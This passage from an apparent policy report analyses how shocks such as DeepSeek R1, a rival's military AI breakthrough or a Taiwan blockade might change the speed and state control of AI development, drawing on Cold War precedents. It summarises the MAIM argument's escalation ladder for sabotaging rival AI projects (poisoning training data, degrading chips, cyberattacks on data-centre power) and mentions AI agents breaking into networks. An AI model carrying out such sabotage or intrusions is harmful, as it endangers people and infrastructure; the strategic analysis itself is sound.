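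The reversal counts against the idea that R1 convinced the White House of a grave danger. A president who thought China was close to a decisive breakthrough would have little reason to sell it more compute for a share of the revenue. Supporters of the sales could reply that China's dependence on Nvidia gives Washington influence over China and slows the Chinese chip industry. Either way, the government gained a say in a chip company's exports but no new authority over what the labs built.

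### The AI Action Plan

Trump ordered the AI Action Plan on January 23, 2025, three days after R1's release but four days before the market fell. The plan came from his campaign promise to replace Biden's AI policy, and the published version focused on removing regulation, building data centers and exporting American AI. R1 could have influenced the plan's contents without triggering the plan.

Two parts of the plan fit R1 especially well. It encouraged American companies to release open models, the kind that had won DeepSeek users around the world, and it told the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and propaganda. In September the department published an evaluation in which DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. By then, competition had pushed OpenAI to release open-weight models of its own without any instruction from the government.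 Sam Altman had conceded in the days after the market fall that the company had been on the wrong side of history about openness.

### Is the Genesis Mission a state AGI program?

The Genesis Mission, which Trump compared to the Manhattan Project, looks most like a state program on paper. Under his order in the Federal Register, the Energy Department is building a platform that combines its national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data and AI tools. Researchers use it to train models for particular scientific fields and to run AI agents that test hypotheses, sometimes using robotic laboratories. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them.

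The Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists challenges including finding the causes of chronic disease, improving the power grid, designing parts for nuclear weapons and tracing biological attacks, but it does not list building AGI.

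The headline $5 billion is a total of commitments from more than 15 agencies, including over $1.3 billion that the Pentagon expected to provide in fiscal 2027, GovConWire reported. The Energy Department chose its first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). These projects share only about $300 million, judging by AIP's report that the largest award, $60 million for nuclear energy, was about a fifth of the total. Universities lead 168 of them and national laboratories lead 87 (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). By October the number of projects had reached 297, and the department was describing the work as "Super Intelligence for science" (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*,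 2026).

Congress has been less enthusiastic. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and that a Senate draft would provide at most about $468 million for Genesis work. The program's director, Darío Gil, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding". *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that overall federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. Gil has denied reports that the office was diverting research money to Genesis, Zhang writes. These sums are small next to the $500 billion that Stargate, the private data center plan Trump announced the day after R1's release, was supposed to spend. A government that believed it was in an emergency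 race would probably not be arguing over them.

The Genesis Mission is therefore a state program that uses AI, but not a state AGI program. It depends on the companies that a state AGI program would direct or replace. In December 2025, 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed agreements to take part, according to PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*. Companies have since pledged $2.5 billion in compute, access to models and other support, Wilkinson reports. The order sets rules for outsiders who use federal data and computers, but it does not let officials decide what the labs train or release.

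Someone could still see the order as a foundation for a state AGI program. The order refers to "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", and the platform must support large-scale training. A future president would already have secure computers, vetted researchers and working agreements with the leading labs. Turning them into a state AGI program would take much more compute, researchers who know how to train frontier models, and money that Congress has so far been unwilling to provide even for a more modest goal.

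There is little sign that R1 triggered the Genesis Mission. The order speaks of a race but names neither DeepSeek nor China. *Genesis Mission Seeks to Bolster Scientific Discovery, National Security, Energy Dominance* (Crossan and Franco, 2025) describes it as building on the January 2025 order and the AI Action Plan. *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’* (Hendrix, 2025) connects it to the plan's promise of large scientific datasets. The Energy Department had already proposed a similar program in 2024, and two senators had introduced a bill to give that program $12 billion over five years. R1 may still have made talk of a race more persuasive.

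### Was the shock too weak?

One reading is that R1 cannot show how Washington would react to a real breakthrough. It was a commercial product that anyone could download and examine, it harmed nobody, and it caught up with American models without clearly passing them. Within two weeks, OpenAI released o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model of similar cost. R1 also came from a private company owned by a hedge fund, and Beijing did not take the company over, so Americans who wanted to copy China's success had no state project to imitate. Evidence of a secret or military system could cause much greater alarm.

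Publicity alone cannot explain the mild response. The Soviet satellite Sputnik was also public and harmless, yet Congress created NASA within a year of its launch in 1957. But Sputnik implied that Soviet missiles could reach the United States, while R1 implied no comparable military threat. The United States also had no commercial space industry that could respond in 1957, whereas in 2025 it had several companies already spending heavily to stay ahead of DeepSeek.

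The other interpretation is that R1 revealed Washington's lasting preference for helping companies rather than replacing them. Trump's first reaction, the Action Plan and the Genesis agreements all fit this view. But much of this help was already under way, so it is better evidence of what the administration wanted before R1 than of how it reacts to a shock. The measures most likely to have been caused or hastened by R1, the device bans and the H20 requirement, restricted dealings with China. The evidence also comes from a single administration that disliked regulation.

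The two readings are compatible. The response to R1 suggests that when a rival catches up commercially and American companies can still compete, Washington leaves the work to them. It tells us much less about what officials would do if the companies fell behind or investors stopped paying. For a few days, the market fall raised the possibility that investors would stop, but the companies kept building data centers, and the government never had to decide whether to replace private money with its own.

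### Chinese models in 2026

By 2026 the debate had shifted from how cheaply Chinese companies could train models to how those models gained their abilities and who used them. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers, and argued for stronger chip controls. By the autumn, hackers were running DeepSeek's models in Artex. American politicians also cited China's progress as a reason not to slow down at home, as Johnson did in September. Chinese models came up regularly in disputes over American policy, but they did not lead Washington to build a rival model of its own.

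## What would evidence of a rival's military AI breakthrough do?

Anyone could download and test DeepSeek R1, but a rival's military breakthrough would probably be secret. Officials would then have to infer it from incomplete evidence, and might have to respond before they knew what the rival had.

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee from the research organization RAND, describes two forms a breakthrough could take. AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as the ability to disable an enemy's defenses in a single cyberattack. Or it might gradually shift the military balance as armed forces adopted it, for example by favoring those that search over those that hide. A wonder weapon would leave little time to check the evidence, while a gradual shift might never produce a single event that could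 trigger a state AGI program.

### How the evidence would arrive

The most dramatic evidence would be a battlefield result. If a rival's drones destroyed a well-defended air base and almost all of them survived, the defenders would not know whether the cause was better AI, stolen codes, careful planning or skilled human pilots.

If soldiers captured one of the drones, engineers could examine its software. But a drone can carry only a small model, which the rival might have trained with the help of a much stronger one in a data center. Or the rival might have adapted a model that anyone can download.

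An intercepted message would reveal what someone in the rival's government believed, or wanted a superior to believe. Program managers exaggerate to get money, and a government that suspects eavesdropping can plant a false report.

A run of intelligence losses would be the hardest evidence to interpret. If a country's spies kept getting arrested and it could no longer intercept useful messages, the rival might have an AI system that identified agents or broke codes, but the losses could also have causes unrelated to AI. Between 2010 and 2012, China dismantled much of the CIA's spy network there, and American investigators disagreed for years over whether to blame a traitor or a compromised communications system. The encryption weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026 could also explain future losses. A rival that had broken a code would try to hide its success, perhaps by not acting on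 some of what it learned.

A nuclear test releases radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but training an AI model leaves no comparable trace. Satellites can photograph a large data center, but the pictures don't show what it is computing.

### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. On September 9 the CIA's director informed President Truman of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific, Foreign Policy reports. Intelligence officials were not yet sure of the cause. Further analysis pointed to a Soviet bomb, and Truman announced the news two weeks later.

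Five days before the first Soviet atomic test, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Steury (2005) explains in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium, and believed that Western controls on ore and equipment were holding the program back. Yet a source at a German chemical plant had reported shipments to the Soviet Union of 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for that much pure calcium was making uranium metal. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union lacked the ore for so large a program, so they kept their estimate.

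An agency that judged China's AI by its known supply of chips could make the same mistake. Smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips or training methods that need less computing power could make China's AI more capable than the agency estimated.

The Soviet test forced a decision about the hydrogen bomb, which American scientists had studied since the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear weapons work, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build it. The eight members who met in October 1949 thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none endorsed making it a high priority (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

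Their main objection was that the bomb's power had no upper limit. It could devastate hundreds of square miles, so using it would kill huge numbers of civilians, and the majority warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They also saw little military need for it, because if the Soviet Union used a super, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its many atomic bombs. The committee still supported other weapons work, and the same report called for more atomic bombs suited to the battlefield and for studies of how to produce more bomb material.

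Six members wanted the United States to renounce the super unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They argued that even without inspectors, the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge.

The Atomic Energy Commission's memorandum to Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), records that the five commissioners also split. Three opposed building the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow in secret about international controls first, then build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Dean argued that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly.

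On January 31, 1950, President Truman directed the Atomic Energy Commission to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible (Truman 1950). The commission and the Defense Department would together set the scale and pace of the work. In public, Truman described this as continuing existing work until the world had a satisfactory plan for controlling atomic energy. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear weapon nine months later, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

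The physicist Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, later concluded that the advisers were basically correct (*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*). Dean's worry was also reasonable, because Soviet scientists had begun work on such a weapon before Truman's decision. American restraint alone might not have stopped them, and the majority had knowingly accepted that risk.

The Soviet test clearly contributed to Truman's decision. The commission told him that it had been reviewing its entire program since the test was discovered. The program accelerated, but state control barely changed because nuclear weapons work was already a government monopoly. AI is in private hands, so a similar shock would also raise the question of whether the government should take control of its development.

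### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik. American intelligence agencies then had to predict how many of these missiles the Soviets would build. According to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, in a 1960 estimate the Air Force expected about 200 by mid-1961, the Army and Navy expected about 50, and the CIA's figure was in between. The journalist Fred Kaplan said at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that the actual number in 1961 was four.

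The errors had several causes. The Air Force would get more missiles if the Soviet force looked large. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the CIA at first believed him. Spy planes found no large missile force but had not covered the whole country, so analysts could not rule one out. President Eisenhower could not rebut critics in public without revealing the secret flights.

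Satellites largely settled the matter. The first successful one, in August 1960, returned more usable pictures than all 24 spy plane flights over the Soviet Union. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented and kept its estimate of about 50.

By then, alarm over the Soviet launches had helped start or speed up about a dozen American weapons programs. The buildup continued after the estimate fell. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended 150 more Minuteman missiles and six more Polaris submarines for the 1963 budget. The United States eventually built 1,000 Minutemen. Kennedy had asked why the country needed so many missiles. The historian Timothy Naftali described the answer as political, because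 nobody wanted to be responsible if the Soviet Union later surged ahead.

A mistaken estimate therefore helped drive the buildup, but correcting the estimate did not end the buildup. After an American official revealed in a speech that the United States was ahead, Khrushchev put more pressure on the country around the world, which Naftali believes led to the Cuban missile crisis.

Private contractors such as Boeing and Lockheed built much of the new arsenal. The government decided what it wanted and paid for it, without taking over the companies. Frontier labs could work for the military on similar terms.

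### Four possible responses

A government that believed a rival had made a military AI breakthrough could build its own program, sabotage or threaten to sabotage the rival's, cut off the rival's access to chips and knowledge, negotiate, or combine these responses. Each response depends on a different assumption about the evidence.

| Response | Effect on speed | Effect on state control over labs | What officials must believe |
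|---|---|---|---|
| State program | Acceleration | Large increase | The labs cannot catch up by themselves |
| Sabotage or deterrence | Slows the rival, and perhaps both sides | More government security at labs, which become targets | They know what to disable, and when |
| Denial of chips and knowledge | Slows the rival; secrecy may also slow labs at home | More say over sales, staff and publications | The rival still needs outside supplies |
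| Negotiation | Restriction, if it sets limits | Inspectors would need access to labs | They could detect cheating in time |

Officials would probably try first to deny the rival technology through export controls, because the laws already exist and officials turned to them after DeepSeek released R1. They risk overestimating how well denial works, as the CIA did with uranium.

If the labs were willing to work for the military, a state program would be slower than relying on them and harder to justify. Mitre advises the government to set up computing facilities where military staff can experiment with AI and to plan for the possibility that China gets ahead. Neither step requires the government to build its own frontier models. A state program would become more attractive if the rival's advantage seemed to come from something that companies could not legally or safely use, such as classified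 weapons data.

### The security dilemma

A country that arms itself for protection can make its neighbors feel less safe. If they arm in response, the country may end up less secure than before. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when others cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

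Frontier AI closely fits the second condition because attackers and defenders can use the same models. The NSA has reportedly used Mythos against Chinese networks, and Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the agency to help with cyber operations against China. US officials might see this work as preparation for defending the country, but Beijing probably would not.

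Triolo reports that Chinese analysts see those engineers, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, as proof that Washington will not let a private company's values limit a strategic technology. Many American analysts regard China's labs as effectively nationalized. Triolo has found no evidence that Chinese labs are as deeply involved with the military as American labs are, but an American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services.

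These beliefs affect how each government would interpret ambiguous evidence. If Beijing assumes that every American lab is part of a weapons program, it may treat an ordinary product launch as a military advance. Washington could make the same mistake about a Chinese model. Soft nationalization makes this worse, because each new tie between a government and its labs gives the other side more reason to assume that the labs' work is military.

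### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the fear of sabotage could prevent a race. The paper calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The argument is that rivals would fear a country's pursuit of superintelligence, because that country could dominate them if it kept control of the technology and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They would therefore disable the project before it finished, and a government that expected this would have little reason to start.

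Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a country could escalate against a rival's AI project. It would begin by spying on the project, and could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data center's cooling or power systems, and then bomb the site. Finally, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the default situation, but that governments need to maintain it. The paper recommends that each side make its escalation ladder clear, so that the other does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. It also recommends that governments build large data centers away from cities, agree not to fortify them, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

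On this view, an American Manhattan Project for AI would invite attack. Satellites could easily spot a huge compound in the desert, and many of the top researchers it would need are Chinese nationals. Burying the data center could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, insiders or hackers could sabotage it.

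*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that MAIM differs from racing, because mutual deterrence would slow both sides. But it warns that if projects became hard to sabotage by stealth, the only credible threat left would be a missile strike, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because training runs often fail for innocent reasons and a hacker could therefore do serious damage without leaving an obvious sign of attack. But they also want labs to protect their models from thieves and terrorists, and better security would make stealthy sabotage harder.

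MAIM also requires good intelligence. During the missile gap, the Air Force's forecast of Soviet missiles was 50 times too high, and a similar error about AI could lead a government to attack a harmless project. Labs may be easier to spy on than missile sites. Hendrycks and colleagues think that hacking employees' phones or workplace chat would often be enough, though a closed military laboratory would be much harder to penetrate.

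Finally, sabotage may be too weak a threat, because a ruined training run wastes money and time, while nuclear retaliation could destroy a country. A determined government could try again with backup copies and a second data center. Supporters can reply that attackers could strike repeatedly, and that the standoff only has to last until the countries agree on inspections. So far, fear of sabotage has not visibly slowed the American labs, which built much stronger models in 2025 and 2026. Perhaps neither government yet considers the other's projects dangerous enough to attack.

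If governments took the threat seriously, MAIM could increase state control even while it slowed AI development. A company cannot defend itself against a foreign intelligence service for long alone. It would need government protection, vetted staff and probably inspectors, and the officials who provided these would expect a say in what it trained.

### Could talks displace a race?

The United States and China began discussing AI in 2026 without a proven military breakthrough on either side. According to Triolo, Mythos was the main reason a dialogue was under consideration when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. By late September, the two governments had held their first AI dialogue, even though Trump was rejecting guardrails in public (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the White House that week, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while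 Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *'Under human control'*).

The September summit created the channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next exchange was due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. They did not define superintelligence in any detail, and Washington had tightened its limits on advanced chips just before the meeting (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that promise.

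This is close to what Triolo had predicted that summer, a "guardrailed competition" in which the two countries reach narrow understandings while the main race continues. The incident channel could still be useful in a crisis. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese network, Washington could say quickly that it had not ordered the attack. The channel would help much less with a suspected breakthrough, because a government would deny having a secret weapon whether it had one or not.

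Talks would have a better chance of replacing a race if each side could detect cheating early. Fermi and Rabi could propose a pledge without inspectors because a hydrogen bomb test was detectable. Satellites later let Washington and Moscow check the missile limits they agreed on in 1972. An AI agreement would need similar means of verification, such as chip tracking and inspections of large data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a site and report only whether it was complying, which would protect its secrets, but they admit the idea is speculative.

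Both governments would also have to believe they could survive being second for a while. Oppenheimer's committee could recommend restraint because the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate. Leaders who think the first country to build AGI will gain a permanent advantage have no such reassurance, and evidence that a rival is close would make them less willing to wait. Negotiators would therefore do better to agree on inspections before a crisis than after one.

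Like Barnett's proposed limits, a successful agreement would probably increase state control, because each government would have to enforce it on its own companies.

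## What would a blockade of Taiwan or a war over it do to AI development?

A blockade of Taiwan or a war over it would cut off most of the new chips that frontier labs rely on to grow. Other triggers mainly change what leaders believe or what voters demand, but this one would also create a physical shortage, and governments would have to decide who got the remaining chips. AI development would therefore probably slow even as state control increased.

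### Taiwan's part in making AI chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed and sold by others. It produces more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Fortune (2026), and nearly all of the world's AI compute depends on it, according to Taipei Times (2026). Its share of the whole foundry market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026).

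Making an AI chip takes several months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that factories make the logic dies, which do the calculations, about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Other companies, mostly South Korean, supply stacks of fast memory. About eight weeks before shipment, TSMC joins the dies and memory in a packaging process called CoWoS.

In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and fast memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other dies went into phones and other computers. Packaging and memory therefore limited the supply of AI chips more than the dies did.

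TSMC is building factories, known as fabs, outside Taiwan. Their manufacturing processes are labeled in nanometers (nm), and a smaller number means a newer process. The table shows the state of these fabs in late 2026.

| Plant | Product | State |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | 4 nm chips | In production |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm chips | Built; volume production due in 2027 |
| Arizona, third fab | 2 nm chips and newer | Equipment due from September 2027 |
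| Arizona, fourth and fifth fabs | 2 nm chips and newer | Early construction |
| Arizona, packaging | Advanced packaging | Due by 2029 |
| Kumamoto, Japan | Older chips; 3 nm planned | First fab in production since late 2024 |
| Dresden, Germany | Chips for cars and industry | Under construction |

The dates for the Arizona fabs come from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) and the City of Phoenix. TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on December 4, at a ceremony that Trump attended. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a new $100 billion pledge on top of an earlier $265 billion, but this may be the same extra $100 billion that TSMC announced in July.

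Arizona's most serious gap is in packaging. TSMC plans to open its own packaging plant there by 2029 (Brown, 2026, *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap*). But the market research firm TrendForce reported that the first plant would focus on a different process, leaving CoWoS dependent on Taiwan. An AI die made in Phoenix may therefore still have to go to Taiwan for packaging before anyone can use it. In June 2026 TSMC signed a ten-year deal with the American company Amkor to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). Intel also has advanced packaging plants in the United States, but moving a chip to another company's process usually means redesigning and retesting it.

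About 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2 nm and newer chips will be in Arizona once the company finishes the fabs it had announced there before July. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said TSMC was also building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan. Developing a new chip technology and bringing it to full production now takes five to seven years. A government that started replacing Taiwan's output on the first day of a crisis would probably see little benefit before the crisis ended.

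### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

In a quarantine, China's coast guard would stop and inspect ships, presenting this as ordinary law enforcement. In a blockade, its armed forces would close Taiwan's ports and airspace. An invasion would add missile strikes and landings. The effect on chips depends largely on electricity and on air traffic, since finished chips are small and valuable enough to leave the island by plane.

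| Action | When chip exports would stop | Likely recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine of ships | Perhaps never, or after weeks if fuel and chemicals run short | Weeks to months |
| Full blockade | Within days if flights stop | Months, if the fabs are undamaged |
| Invasion | Almost at once | Years, if the fabs or their staff are lost |

These times are rough judgments, since no one has tried any of the three against a modern chip industry. Even a brief stoppage would disrupt supply long after it ended. If the fabs had to start again with new dies, the first finished AI chips would ship about four months after the restart.

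*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham 2023) describes a CSIS war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, run 24 times with different assumptions. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing and Taiwan remained self-governing, but China won when Taiwan fought alone. Even when the United States and its allies won in the games, they lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of planes and dozens of ships, and the war wrecked Taiwan's economy.

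For *Lights Out?*, Cancian and colleagues (2025) ran 26 war games of a blockade of Taiwan set in 2028. Each covered 20 weeks, and the Chinese side's actions ranged from coast guard inspections to missile attacks on American and Japanese bases, according to Defense News (2025). The researchers also varied factors such as whether Japan joined in, how well Taiwan had protected its infrastructure, and how many cargo ships were available for convoys.

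Energy was Taiwan's weak point. If no fuel got through, natural gas would run out in about ten days and coal in about seven weeks. Chip fabs need a large, uninterrupted supply of electricity, so they could stop long before the island ran out of food. The AI agents that broke into Taiwanese government networks in July 2026 had also looked for weaknesses at energy companies. CSIS concluded that a blockade would not be a low-risk option for Beijing, because it would create pressure to escalate that is hard to contain.

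The war games can't be used to estimate either side's odds of winning, because their designers chose the assumptions and how often to run each one. Who wins may also matter less for AI than for Taiwan. A successful defense that left the fabs without power or staff for a year would deprive the labs of nearly as much new compute as a defeat.

Estimates of the economic damage vary with what they count. The research firm Rhodium Group calculated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, not counting sanctions or knock-on effects. In 2023 the Institute for Economics and Peace put the first-year loss from a blockade at $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics modeled wider effects and estimated losses of about 5% of world output for a blockade and 10%, or $10 trillion, for a war. In its war scenario, output fell by 40%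 in Taiwan, 17% in China and 7% in the United States. All three estimates predate most of the recent boom in AI investment, so they probably understate how much American investors would now lose.

### How much compute growth would a cutoff remove?

A simple formula shows the effect on compute. Suppose the stock of installed AI chips normally multiplies by *g* each year. New chips then add *g* − 1 times the existing stock. If a crisis removes a share *s* of the new chips, the stock multiplies by only:

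1 + (*g* − 1)(1 − *s*)

If the stock of chips normally triples each year and the crisis removes 90% of new chips, the stock grows by a factor of 1.2 instead of 3. The labs' existing chips keep working, but the labs lose most of the increase they were counting on.

Merging the labs then becomes more tempting. Combining four labs of equal size would give one organization four times the compute that any of them had alone. A single lab would need about 1.3 years to grow that much at the pre-crisis rate of 3x per year (log 4 ÷ log 3), but 7.6 years at the post-crisis rate of 1.2x (log 4 ÷ log 1.2). An official who saw little reason to force a merger in peacetime might now see it as the only quick way to get much more compute.

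Current estimates can replace the illustrative growth rate. New AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that continues, the total stock will eventually grow about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute has grown faster, roughly quadrupling each year, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

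The share of chips lost is harder to estimate. In the first months of a full blockade, the share lost outside China could be close to 100% because of the packaging problem. The 90% figure roughly matches TSMC's share of advanced production, and 70% is a guess at the share lost once the Arizona fabs are finished and packaging is available nearby.

| Case | *g* | *s* | Growth after the cut | Merging four labs is worth, before | After |
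|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 years | 7.6 years |
| World stock at current pace | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.15 | 1.5 years | 9.9 years |
| OpenAI's pace, 2023–2025 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1 year | 5.3 years |
| World stock, Arizona finished | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.45 | 1.5 years | 3.7 years |

The figures in the last column depend on what happens to the factories that survive. The formula assumes that each year's new chips remain the same fraction of the stock. If the surviving factories instead grew as fast as the whole industry had been growing, the lab in the first row would quadruple its compute in just over three years. If their output stayed flat, the lab would need 15 years. A merger becomes more valuable in either case, but the figure of 7.6 is very uncertain.

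The formula also leaves out several things:

- Chips fail. If a tenth of the stock broke each year and nobody could replace it, growth in the first row would drop from 1.2 to 1.1.
- Stockpiles and chips already on their way would postpone the shortage, probably by months.
- Training methods improve. At the slow end of the range Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year. Counting that as extra compute, a merger would be worth about 0.6 years before the crisis and 1.1 after it. This greatly weakens the case for a takeover, although labs also need compute for the experiments that produce better methods.
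- Data centers are hard to combine. The largest known one, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has the power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Training one model across several such sites requires very fast connections between them, and the labs use different kinds of chips and software.

A merger would also take compute away from customers, since labs use much of their compute to run their models. The government would have to choose between a larger training run and the services that businesses, and perhaps the military, depend on.

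### Who would get the remaining chips?

A government that wanted more compute could look for it outside the frontier labs, which Epoch AI finds probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total at that time above 15 million H100 equivalents. The five companies' share was roughly six times what OpenAI used, though it included some of the chips OpenAI rents. Officials could greatly increase one lab's compute by redirecting cloud capacity to it, without a merger.

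In a war, governments could also redirect factories outside Taiwan, putting AI or weapons chips ahead of phones. AI chips used only 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, so one such factory with 6% of the world's capacity could in principle have made half of that year's AI dies. Tim Cook, who was Apple's chief executive when it placed its first Arizona orders, said in December 2026 that the Phoenix site would have made more than 100 million Apple chips by the end of the year. The share of AI chips lost would therefore depend partly on policy, although packaging would still limit how many dies became usable chips.

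This kind of rationing could follow the American model from the Second World War. The War Production Board stopped the production of civilian cars in February 1942. Under its Controlled Materials Plan, the military services and other agencies stated how much steel, copper and aluminum they needed, and the board divided the supply among them. The factories mostly stayed privately owned, but the government decided much of what they made. A board that divided chips and cloud capacity the same way would have more control over AI than any American agency has had so far.

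The legal obstacles would be lower than in peacetime. The president could use the Defense Production Act, if Congress had kept it in force, and a provision of military law that applies when the country is at war or war is imminent. That provision lets the president require a company to supply products it can make, even if it does not usually make them, and seize its plant if it refuses. The Communications Act also gives the president wartime powers over communications facilities. Lawyers would dispute whether the military provision or the Communications Act covers a data center or an AI model. If the United States stayed out of the fighting during a quarantine, the president might not have these wartime powers.

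Electricity would become a smaller problem for the labs. Data centers now compete for power because so many new chips are arriving. With few new chips, some planned data centers would stand empty. The government might still give military computing priority on the grid. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run during a war or a shortage.

Militaries would probably favor existing models. Commanders would want AI within weeks to sort intelligence, find targets, defend networks and plan repairs, while training a much better model could take most of a year and might fail. Running existing models for these uses also takes compute, so a state could take control of most AI compute without starting an AGI program.

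Past governments made different choices about whether to pursue a long project during a war. In September 1942 the Manhattan Project gained the right to use the highest priority rating for materials. It also borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to make electrical equipment, because copper was scarce. The German army, which did not expect an atomic bomb in time to affect the war, had given up control of its uranium research earlier that year. In a war over Taiwan, leaders might reserve scarce chips for AGI if they expected it within a year or two, but they would have strong reasons to use the chips for the war if they expected it later.

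A chip shortage without a war might lead to much less government intervention. When a global chip shortage halted car factories in 2021, the US Commerce Department asked companies for information about their supplies. In July 2022, Congress approved about $52 billion for the chip industry. The government helped pay for new factories, including TSMC's in Arizona, and did not ration chips. But carmakers mostly needed cheap older chips, and the shortage came from a surge in demand that the market could eventually meet. A blockade would be deliberate and would affect chips that intelligence agencies and weapons makers also need.

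### Slower growth or more state direction?

The loss of new chips is more certain than state direction of AI development. The loss would begin whatever Washington decided, and no government could replace the missing factories within a year or two. State direction would depend on choices, including whether the United States fights and whether officials think another year of training AI models would help.

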